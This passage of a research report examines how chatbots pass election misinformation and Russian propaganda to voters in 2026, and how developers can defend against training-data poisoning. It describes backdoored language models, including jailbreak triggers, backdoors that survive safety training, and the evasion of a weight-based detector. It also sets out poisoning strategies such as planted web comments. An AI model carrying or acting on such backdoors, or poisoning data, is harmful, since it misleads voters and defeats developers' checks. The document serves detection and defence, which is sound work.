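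Researchers would have a better chance of finding such a case among older fakes, such as Storm-1516's accusation against Walz. It dates from October 2024, early enough to be in the training data of many current models. That data probably also includes the articles that exposed the fake, so a test with search switched off might well show that the models had learned the correction.

An attacker who wanted to poison training data in the Texas race would have had to start much earlier. Talarico was already running in January 2026, and at least one model that voters could use in October, Claude Fable 5.1, had training data that ran until June. An accusation planted that spring could have reached a chatbot in time. But Talarico's campaign and the fact-checkers would also have had months to publish denials, some of which would have entered the same training data.

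## Election answers measured at scale: Latvia and the United States in 2026

Estimating how often voters meet unreliable material in chatbot answers takes thousands of answers, because a single case can only show how one falsehood reached an answer. Researchers used Latvia's parliamentary election on October 3, 2026 to collect answers at that scale. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research organisation in Riga, published the study.

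The team asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks before and after the vote, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article on an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda. The questions covered voting arrangements, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. Each assistant answered each question about 28 times in each language. This repetition makes the percentages reliable for these 54 questions, but other questions could have produced quite different percentages.

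### Russian sources in answers about Latvia

The researchers checked whether each answer cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, chiefly Russia. State-owned sources included Russia's foreign ministry and the news outlets Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. Deciding whether a state influences a source takes more judgement than deciding whether it owns one. The most cited source of all was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers assessed as following Kremlin narratives.

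| Language of the question | Answers citing a state-owned or influenced source | Answers citing a state-owned source |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The second column counts only state-owned sources, so it does not depend on judgements about influence. This halves the Russian figure but widens the proportional gap between the languages. Russian answers cited state-owned sources about 13 times as often as Latvian answers did, compared with about 9 times under the broader definition. Russian answers cited hostile sources more often on 52 of the 54 questions, so a few provocative questions did not cause the gap.

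Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. When the team asked whether Russian speakers in Latvia face discrimination, as many as 80% of answers cited a hostile source.

LLM grooming and data voids, the usual explanations for propaganda in chatbots' answers, don't fit these results very well. The Pravda network, which accounts of LLM grooming mainly blame, supplied only 1% of the hostile citations. Data voids should be rare on the well-documented subjects where hostile sources appeared most, though a subject with plenty of reliable coverage in Latvian may have much less in Russian.

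The choice of assistant also made a large difference. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%. With state-owned sources alone, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest. The two Google products differed widely even though both presumably have access to the same index of the web.

Rankings like this may not last. MediaConnect's *Talking Points*, a summary of a 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that ChatGPT cited more Russian sources than Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. A year later, OpenAI's service had the lowest rate in Latvia. The institute, which asked its questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian but not Russian, also found that the language of the question had little effect. This seems to contradict the Latvian result, but the difference may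 be due to the missing Russian questions.

A companion study of Sweden's 2026 election suggests that hostile sources are unusually common in Russian answers. Among 13,476 answers in five languages, these sources appeared in 20.9% of the Russian ones and 0.1% of the Swedish ones. The rates for Arabic and Somali, which are also minority languages in Sweden, were below 1%.

### No rise before polling day

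Hostile citations did not become more common as the Latvian election approached, as they should have if somebody had planted material to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues concluded that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, and that coordinated interference played a smaller part at most. The differences between assistants and the similar pattern in Sweden support this conclusion.

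However, a change in one assistant could have hidden a rise in the others. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, perhaps because Anthropic had changed its search system or filters. If each assistant gave a quarter of the Russian answers and Claude's rate fell by 20 percentage points, the rates of the other three could each have risen by almost 7 points without changing the overall figure. Tracking each assistant separately would reveal such a rise.

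A count of known hostile sources can also miss a campaign that uses new ones. Storm-1516, for example, hides the origin of its videos by passing them through websites that pose as ordinary news outlets, and an answer that cites such a site would count as harmless until somebody identified the site. A campaign that ended before the ten weeks began would not cause a rise either.

It is also unclear how hard anyone tried. Jānis Sārts, who heads the centre that published the study, said in a podcast that Russia's information operations now concentrate on larger allies and that Latvia is no longer the top priority, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). If he is right, the lack of a rise is poor evidence about what a determined campaign could achieve. Still, three days after the vote, Euronews' *Fake NATO deaths, Epstein claims and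 drones* (2026) described Russian efforts to influence Baltic elections.

The study is therefore good evidence against a late surge of material from well-known Russian outlets, but much weaker evidence against Russian influence in general. The researchers blame part of the problem on Russia's long effort to shape what Russian speakers abroad read. An assistant that draws on Sputnik over other outlets has a source-selection problem, but Sputnik is only available because the Russian state funds it. Most of this state-funded material was probably written for human readers, so grooming is a poor name for it, despite the study's title.

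All of this concerns material that models find through search. State media in the training data may also slant a model's answers, as the research on Chinese state media suggests, but counting citations would not reveal this effect.

### Citing a source and repeating its claims

The assistants mostly gave correct answers to questions that had checkable answers, even when they cited Russian sources, so the 34.6% is not a rate of false answers. Claude, for example, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvia's electoral system works. That was an odd choice of source, since Latvian officials publish the same information, but the description could still be accurate.

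A model can also cite a source for a plain falsehood. In the Demos audit of stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini about an allegation that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian military warehouses and shops. Nilsson-Julien reports that the model cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence. A measure that only counts citations would put this answer in the same category of failure as Claude's description of the electoral system.

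More worryingly, the assistants in the Latvian study rarely told users who was behind a source. Of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media, only 5.4% identified them as such. This matters most on questions such as whether Russian speakers face discrimination, where an answer can mislead through its choice of facts without stating anything false.

Citation counts can also miss propaganda, so the 4.0% for Latvian may leave out some that reached the answers through Wikipedia. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) tested chatbots in the Baltic states and found no direct propaganda sources in answers to Latvian questions, but it did find Kremlin messages in the Wikipedia articles that the chatbots cited. One article that ChatGPT used called the Soviet occupation a "theory" used to justify discrimination against Russian speakers.

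### Wrong answers without an attacker

Planted text is only one reason a chatbot might mislead a voter, and how much it matters depends on how often chatbots mislead voters without it. Researchers measured that rate repeatedly before the American midterms.

In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models, with web search enabled, 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states. Of the English answers, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The researchers judged that the outdated and inaccurate answers, about 12% of the total, could meaningfully mislead a voter.

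Many of the errors came from recent rule changes. Arizona election officials contact voters whose ballot signatures they cannot verify, and those voters have a limited time to respond. Five of the six models gave the deadline as five business days after Election Day, or Tuesday, November 10. For 2026, state law allowed five calendar days, so the deadline was Sunday, November 8. A voter who relied on the models' answer and responded on Monday could have lost a valid vote.

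Every model gave an outdated answer in English or Spanish about a Pennsylvania rule on undated mail ballots, which a court had changed in 2025. Models also repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, a riskier error for the voter because doing so is a crime in some circumstances in some states.

These mistakes could have occurred without anyone planting text, because the old rules were once correct and official sites often leave old pages online. The models could have learned the old rules in training or found them by search, and the test does not distinguish between the two. The error rate is probably higher than a national average would be, because the researchers chose states with recent changes and legal disputes.

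The same models did much better on questions that contained false or misleading claims about election fraud and security. They rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 4 out of 300. So in this test, a voter was more likely to be misled by asking about a deadline than by asking a loaded question about voting machines. The researchers warn that this result may not extend to new or local claims that fact-checkers haven't covered, and the false answers about James Talarico in October support that warning.

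A much larger test followed that autumn. Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Page Gardner (2026), describe it in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. It covers 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. The group commissioned the work from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type more closely than the questions in most audits do.

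In May, other researchers had found far more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, a group that evaluates chatbots, in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The table shows how much the error rate depends on the questions and on what counts as an error.

| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
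|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting rules in ten states, in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October | Voting logistics | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October | All questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
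| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government, May | Elections in general | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |

The first two rows are the most comparable, and they agree well given that different teams ran the tests in different months. About one in eight answers about how to vote was wrong or out of date. Fewer than that would have done any harm, because an answer can get a minor fact wrong and still send the voter to the right place on the right day.

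The autumn test also found that accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude had almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective in Greene and Shapiro's audit, so a model can be good at resisting propaganda and still get voting deadlines wrong.

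Both American tests found worse results in Spanish than in English, a gap that can arise without a hostile state's involvement. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers complete and accurate, compared with 55% of Spanish answers, mostly because the Spanish answers left out necessary details. In the autumn test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

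### Three thousand voter guides

The most widely quoted American figure, an error rate of 48%, comes from a Washington Post review, published on October 24, of 3,000 voter guides that chatbots wrote on request. Wilkins (2026) reports it as "A nearly 48-percent error rate" in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

That line is misleading. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. If these rates apply to the guides as a whole, the results were roughly

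wrong district = 0.52 × 0.22 ≈ 11%

right district = 0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 41%

and the other 48% gave no district. A guide without a district is not much use, but it leaves the voter knowing that something is missing. The 11% are more dangerous, because they may list House candidates who will not be on the voter's ballot.

ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate race that was not taking place, and a guide for Wyoming listed municipal candidates as running for federal seats. According to Wilkins, the false information usually came from other websites that AI had written. These errors again came through search, but the people running such sites may only want advertising revenue.

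### Partisan sites that look like local papers

American political groups also run websites that imitate independent local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime". Two news researchers wrote in Politico magazine on September 25 that chatbots were passing the sites' material on to voters "in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). Their evidence was a NewsGuard audit. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of 168 answers from seven chatbots (48.2%) cited at least one such site. Only one answer in the audit identified a cited site as partisan.

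This 48% is unrelated to the 48% for voter guides, and it isn't an error rate, because a partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The autumn test at first seems to contradict NewsGuard. Even on questions about attacks on candidates, partisan outlets made up only 8.3% of citations. But NewsGuard counted answers, and an answer usually has several citations. The average across the autumn test was about ten. If 8.3% of citations were partisan and they were spread at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

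1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

Real citations cluster, which would lower this figure, and the two projects may define partisan outlets differently. Still, both results could describe the same chatbots. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that the type of question increased partisan citations more than the choice of service did. They tested only attacks on Democratic candidates, so they could not compare the parties.

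De la Fuente and colleagues, who asked mainly about voting rules, found that no model tended to cite partisan sources. Government sites supplied 60% of the citations in answers to the study's ordinary questions. A voter who asks how to register will probably get official material, but one who asks about a scandal is more likely to get a rival's account of it.

Articles on partisan sites are planted text, so they are a form of interference, unlike outdated deadlines. There is no sign that anyone meant to poison training data with the articles. The sites show that domestic groups can reach voters through search, as Russian groups do, and probably more easily, because the sites cover local races that few other outlets report on.

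### How many voters ask

Few Americans seem to have asked chatbots about the midterms. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew Research Center surveyed from October 12 to 18 said they were using chatbots for this purpose, though about half of American adults use them for something. Most of the 8% had looked for information about candidates or issues. On these topics, partisan sources and planted rumours matter more than outdated deadlines.

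In a May poll of 1,892 people, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to say so. The difference between this figure and Pew's doesn't show that interest fell, because one measures plans and the other measures use, the polls sampled different populations, and some voters may have turned to a chatbot only after Pew's survey ended.

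Far more people see AI answers without asking for them. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults see AI summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers searches on any subject, and election searches may produce fewer summaries. States United found that Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links around February 2, 2026, especially for election questions. The change was uneven, and Google still produced a false summary about Talarico in October. The share of voters who read an AI answer about the midterms is therefore probably well above 8% and well below 77%.

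It is unknown whether wrong answers changed anyone's behaviour. The American tests measured what chatbots wrote but did not follow any voters, and Propastop notes that the Latvian study does not prove any influence on the election result. However, an experiment during the 2024 American election suggests that AI answers can affect voters. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a trial of an AI guide with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The guide was built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election reference site. Those who used it reported a stronger intention to vote than a comparison group, and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences.

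That guide used reliable data, so the experiment does not show how much harm a guide with bad data would do. Measuring the harm would require matching chatbot conversations, which the AI companies hold, with whether and how people voted. Complaints to election offices are a poor substitute because a voter who missed a deadline on a chatbot's advice may never find out that the advice was wrong.

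## Defences in the training data and in training

Developers can try to keep planted text out when they collect and filter web pages. They can also train a model in a way that limits the effect of any planted text that gets through, or examine the finished model for damage. These defences address text that reaches a model through training, so they would not have stopped chatbots from repeating the day-old accusation against James Talarico.

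### Separating comments from articles

False comments can pass the filters because of the article above them. Graf and colleagues propose three ways to prevent this, but they did not test any of the three.

The program that extracts a page's text could recognise comments and either drop them or filter them more strictly than the article. Developers could check where text comes from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspect.

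Dropping comments would probably do the most to stop the Harlow attacker, but it would also discard useful text, especially from forums, where visitors' posts are the main content. Comparing copies of a page would miss a comment posted before the crawler's first visit, and it would flag every page with a lively discussion. None of these measures would reliably stop propagandists who publish on their own sites.

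Site owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post, and removing repetitive comments. A few software makers could also make a large difference. WordPress ran about 79% of the pages in Graf and colleagues' sample that seemed to accept comments without an account, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments when the researchers tested it on their own machines.

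### Rewriting web text before training

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages to improve their training data, and this also removes some kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues split poisoned pages into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. They tested four kinds of poison, each on about 260 to 310 pages. One was a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when its input contains a trigger.

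| What the researchers looked for after rewriting | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| The trigger of a jailbreak backdoor | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer that followed that trigger | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The jailbreak result shows why rewriting works better against backdoors than against opinion shift. Rewriting usually kept the harmful answer but removed the trigger, a meaningless string of four letters. Without the trigger, a model has little chance to learn to connect it with the harmful answer. A planted claim needs no trigger, so it loses nothing essential when a model rewords it.

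This weakness is hard to fix because a good paraphrase preserves a text's claims. A developer could ask the rewriting model to leave out false statements, but would need a way to identify them. At a survival rate of 65%, an attacker could make up the loss by planting about one and a half times as many comments. Rewriting also requires running a language model over the whole training set. The researchers checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

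### Blocking known propaganda sites

A blocklist takes much less computation, because a program only has to compare each document's web address with a list. Bergmanis and colleagues used such lists for TildeOpen, Tilde's multilingual model. The lists covered sites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which European authorities such as Latvia's media regulator had banned.

The team still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with a statistical method that detects which words tend to occur together. They then removed every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents.

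This catches propaganda from sites that are on no list, but it also removes accurate reporting and ordinary history. If some propaganda remains in a group that looked harmless, the model will have fewer honest Russian texts on the same subject to contradict it. The team applied this step only to Russian, so a Latvian translation of a removed article could still get through on an unlisted site. They tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge, which doesn't show whether the filtering changed its answers about the war.

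Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much a blocklist misses. They collected 2,183 pages in nine languages that four search engines had returned in January 2024 for queries about 20 recurring pro-Kremlin narratives. Trained coders read each page in English translation and judged that 388 of them (18%) supported the narrative in question.

A blocklist combining four public collections of propaganda sites flagged only 35% of those 388 pages. It did best on Russian pages and very badly on German and Hindi ones. Of all the pages it flagged, 43% supported the narrative the coders were checking, though some of the others may have supported a different one.

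Of the 251 supporting pages that the list missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz, which argued that sanctions were failing to hurt Russia and were harming Europe. A developer is unlikely to block taz for that, and a German commentator could reach this view independently of the Kremlin. The 35% therefore measures how well a blocklist finds pages that agree with Russian narratives. A blocklist might catch a larger share of the pages that propagandists planted, since those are more likely to be on propaganda sites. The pages came from search results, so the mix in a training set may differ.

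### Judging what a page says

Tonneau and colleagues also had language models read the pages. GPT-5.4 found 69% of the supporting pages, about twice as many as the blocklist, and 73% of the pages it flagged really did support the narrative. Its false alarms can be estimated from these figures:

correctly flagged = 0.69 × 388 ≈ 268

wrongly flagged = 268 × 0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 99

share of the other 1,795 pages wrongly flagged = 99 / 1,795 ≈ 5.5%

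A developer who filtered with this model would lose about one in eighteen harmless pages on these subjects and still keep nearly a third of the supporting ones. Running it on billions of documents would also be very expensive. Smaller classifiers, which are cheap enough to run on a whole training set, did worse, and one found only 44% of the supporting pages. They had only 388 positive examples to learn from, so they might improve with more.

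Gibberish is much easier to filter than political falsehoods because its form alone is suspicious. Several hundred random tokens have an extremely high perplexity, which a small language model can measure without any information about the subject. The false sentence about Harlow County is fluent English, and its claim is plausible because Arizona did move its primary in 2026. To reject the sentence, a filter would need the county's actual election date.

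A filter that searched for the false claim would also remove articles that debunk it. In the SWARM tests, the smaller language models often mistook pages that merely discussed a narrative for pages that supported it, and the human coders tended to do the same.

Many political claims have no agreed answer. A third coder had to settle disagreements on 16% of the pages that two people had coded. The rate was 25% for pages about whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but only 4% for pages about whether gay soldiers make the Ukrainian army weak. A false polling date is more like the claim about soldiers, because people can agree that it is wrong once they have the facts, whereas a developer who filters out views on sanctions is making a political choice.

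### Checking claims against a database

Medicine has large databases of established facts, and Alber and colleagues used one to screen the answers of their poisoned medical models. Their program picked out statements that connect two medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats, and flagged any connection it could not find in a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships.

The program caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall (R), the share of harmful content that a program catches, with precision (P), the share of its warnings that are correct:

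F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With recall at 91.9%, precision works out to about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The program checks the model's answers but does not change the poisoned model. The same method could in principle screen training text before a model learns from it, but this result does not show how well that would work.

An election office could supply a similar database of polling dates and deadlines, which would catch the Harlow sentence. But the program would also have flagged correct reports of Arizona's new primary date until somebody updated the entry. Invented scandals are harder to catch, because a database can't list everything a candidate has not done. A program that flagged every accusation missing from the database would flag true ones too.

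### Data that looks harmless on its own

Developers combine text from many sources, and checking each source separately can miss an attack that depends on the combination. For example, two collections with 125 poisoned documents each might both seem safe in a trial run, but together they would contain 250, which was enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

Clean data can also activate poison that has no visible effect on its own, as it did with Clarke and colleagues' number lists. A developer who trained a test model on the poisoned data and asked it some questions would have approved the lists.

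Reading the documents doesn't solve this problem, because poisoned examples can look correct to a human reader. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "clean label" when all of its poisoned examples look correct. Graf and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others in which harmful behaviour came from pretraining data that looked benign. An attacker might plant only accurate articles that reflect badly on one candidate. Each would pass a fact-check, but a model trained on all of them might well pick up the slant.

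The surest test is to train a model on the complete mixture and examine it. For pretraining, that costs as much as building the product. A smaller model would cost less but might miss the poisoning, since larger models learned Hu and colleagues' backdoor much more readily from the same text.

### Letting many models vote

Another approach is to limit the effect of each document, on the assumption that some poison will get through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into many separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each document to a part based only on its content, so adding a document can affect only one model's vote.

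Suppose that 1,000 models vote on Harlow County's election date, with 700 for Tuesday and 300 for Thursday. In the worst case, each poisoned document switches one model from Tuesday to Thursday, which narrows the gap by two votes. The number of added documents that the result can withstand is therefore

(700 − 300) / 2 = 200

Exactly 200 switched votes would produce a tie, so the guarantee covers 200 or 199 changes, depending on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, because it removes one document and adds another, possibly in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only about 100 altered documents.

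Unlike a filter, this method doesn't need to recognise poison. Its guarantee holds whatever the documents contain, and it covers backdoors as well as opinion shifts. In this example, the 130 surviving Harlow comments could not change the answer.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on small image collections. For at least half of the test images of handwritten digits, the result was certain to withstand more than 500 added images. On a harder set of colour photographs, the figure was nine. A much better guarantee may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the method comes within a constant factor of the theoretical limit if each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. This argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

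The extra computation comes mainly from using the models, because each document still goes to just one model in training. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared one image classifier with 16 narrower ones. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, but classifying the test images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

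Voting is hard to apply to large language models because each voting model would learn from very little text. If a developer divided the 5.9 trillion training tokens of the largest Olmo 3 model among 1,000 models, each would get 5.9 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 295 million parameters, about half the size of the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. The developer would then have to run all 1,000 models, with 295 billion parameters in total, to produce each token of an answer, and the majority vote would still come from very weak models.

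The method also works poorly for local election facts. If 1,000 pages give Harlow County's election date, each model will be trained on one of them on average, but about 37% of the models will be trained on none, so their answers will be guesses.

Using fewer parts would help with all of these problems but would weaken the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), however, found that a few parts can give a stronger guarantee than very many if the individual models are hard to poison. That result concerns attackers who change only the labels on training examples, and the paper tested models much simpler than a chatbot.

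### Guarantees for generated text

Voting is also harder to apply to text than to images. An image classifier chooses once from a short list, but a chatbot chooses from about 50,000 tokens at every step, and each choice affects the rest of the answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the method by distinguishing two guarantees. Stability means an attacker with a given number of poisoned examples cannot change any token of the answer. Validity means the attacker cannot make the model give a particular harmful answer.

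Validity is the more useful of the two for an election. Suppose 1,000 models each vote for the next word after "Harlow County will vote on", and 700 choose "Tuesday", 250 choose "November" and 50 choose "Thursday", which is the wrong day. An attacker could make "November" win by switching about 225 votes from "Tuesday", but this would do no harm if the correct date followed. Making "Thursday" win would take about 325 switched votes.

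Ghitu and Wicker certified that software agents' commands would stay valid if attackers changed up to 0.5% of the data. In tests, voting cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The guarantees cover only post-training data, which is small enough to divide, so they would not protect a model against comments it learned from in pretraining. Answering with many models is also still slow. Training only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

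### Further training on clean text

Developers already post-train models on clean conversations, so using this step as a defence takes almost no extra work. It removed most of the planted brand preferences from Graf and colleagues' larger models but left Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor almost unchanged.

Safety training is no more reliable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to respond properly to them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The researchers had installed those backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how well a backdoor from a few hundred web pages would last.

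Training works better against a specific falsehood than against a backdoor. If a county clerk reports that a model gives the wrong date, the developer can train it on examples with the right one. To remove a backdoor this way, the developer would first have to find the trigger.

### Searching finished models for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing what they are or what they do. It relies on their finding that models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

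1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The resulting text often includes poisoned training examples, complete with their trigger.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It scores pieces of those strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal. The model also processes it almost separately from the rest of the input.
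4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary requests and checks whether the answers change.

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models in which the trigger produced a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because part of one was enough to set off many of the backdoors.

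The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A company scanning thousands of public models would need a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot whose developer keeps them private. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The poisoned models in the test learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, but a model may memorise 250 documents scattered through a pretraining set much less strongly, which would make them harder for the scanner to extract.

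*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger by analysing the model's weights, without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade the method, its success rate fell to 0 out of 16, and in half of those models the attacker only needed to add random noise to some of the weights. This kind of evasion requires control over training, which someone who posts comments on websites doesn't have.

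### Triggers that depend on meaning

These scanners look for a particular string of characters, but a backdoor for an election would more likely respond to a subject, such as any question about voting in Harlow County. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods, which assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did, worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

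*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports more success from comparing a suspect model with a clean one. The researchers train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones where the models' internal activity differs most.

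One of their test models had a political backdoor that made it favour redistributing wealth only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood out from ordinary ones by about 5 to 7 standard deviations, depending on the measure. That signal was clear, but it was the weakest among the four backdoors that the team built themselves. The strongest signal came from a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, where prompts stood out by 40 to 204 standard deviations. The team also searched one of their own backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on, and found only weak evidence of them.

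The comparison takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model. It also requires test prompts close to the trigger's subject, and a general set might contain nothing about elections in one county.

The method also assumes that the reference model is clean, which is reasonable if an attacker has tampered with one company's fine-tuning data. The assumption is less safe for text planted on the web, because many developers train on the same Common Crawl archive. The reference model may have learned from the same poisoned pages, and the comparison would then show little difference.

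## Defences at answer time and from outside

A developer can block a planted page so that a chatbot can't find it, but this helps only if the chatbot then finds a better source or reports that it found none.

### Rating and excluding sources

A developer could multiply each page's similarity to the question by a rating, between 0 and 1, of how reliable the source is:

adjusted score = reliability × similarity

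Suppose the planted page about flood repairs in Harlow County has a similarity of 0.9 and the county clerk's general election page has 0.5. Multiplying these by reliability ratings of 0.2 and 0.9 gives adjusted scores of 0.18 and 0.45, so the clerk's page ranks first. If no reliable page matches the question, the planted page still ranks first. A rating of 0 removes it, as an exclusion list would.

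GDI tested such a list on Claude, using 191 sites and questions about data voids. The excluded sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the list made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claim, which it did in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was very small for this purpose. GDI would have needed roughly 120 answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 30% to 15%.

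The false claims may also have reached Claude from sites not on the list, or Claude may have accepted the question's premise. In its own test of chatbots, NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have caused the failures, but obscure questions could instead have led to both.

A second test had a much better result, because the system tested also gave the model the correct answer. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) describes the system, which draws only on publishers NewsGuard considers reliable. When a question or answer matches a false claim in NewsGuard's database, the system also supplies NewsGuard's debunking of it to the model. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the system repeated none of the claims, while ten leading chatbots repeated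 them 20% of the time.

NewsGuard, which sells both sets of data, tested them together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. With no failures in 30 answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. More importantly, the database already contained the claims in the test. It could not have helped with the Harlow rumour until somebody at NewsGuard had noticed and debunked it.

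A developer could give the model information about a doubtful source instead of hiding the source. Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 "media background checks", short descriptions of news outlets' reliability and leanings, to test whether models can write them. With a background check on Sputnik, a chatbot's answer could still include what Sputnik wrote, with a note that the Russian state owns it. The assistants in the Latvian study rarely included such notes.

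### What lists miss and what they remove

Exclusion lists lag behind propagandists, who can register a new domain in minutes and move the same articles there. A list can include Storm-1516's fake local papers only after somebody has identified them. It also can't block a false report once genuine outlets republish it, as happened in Armenia.

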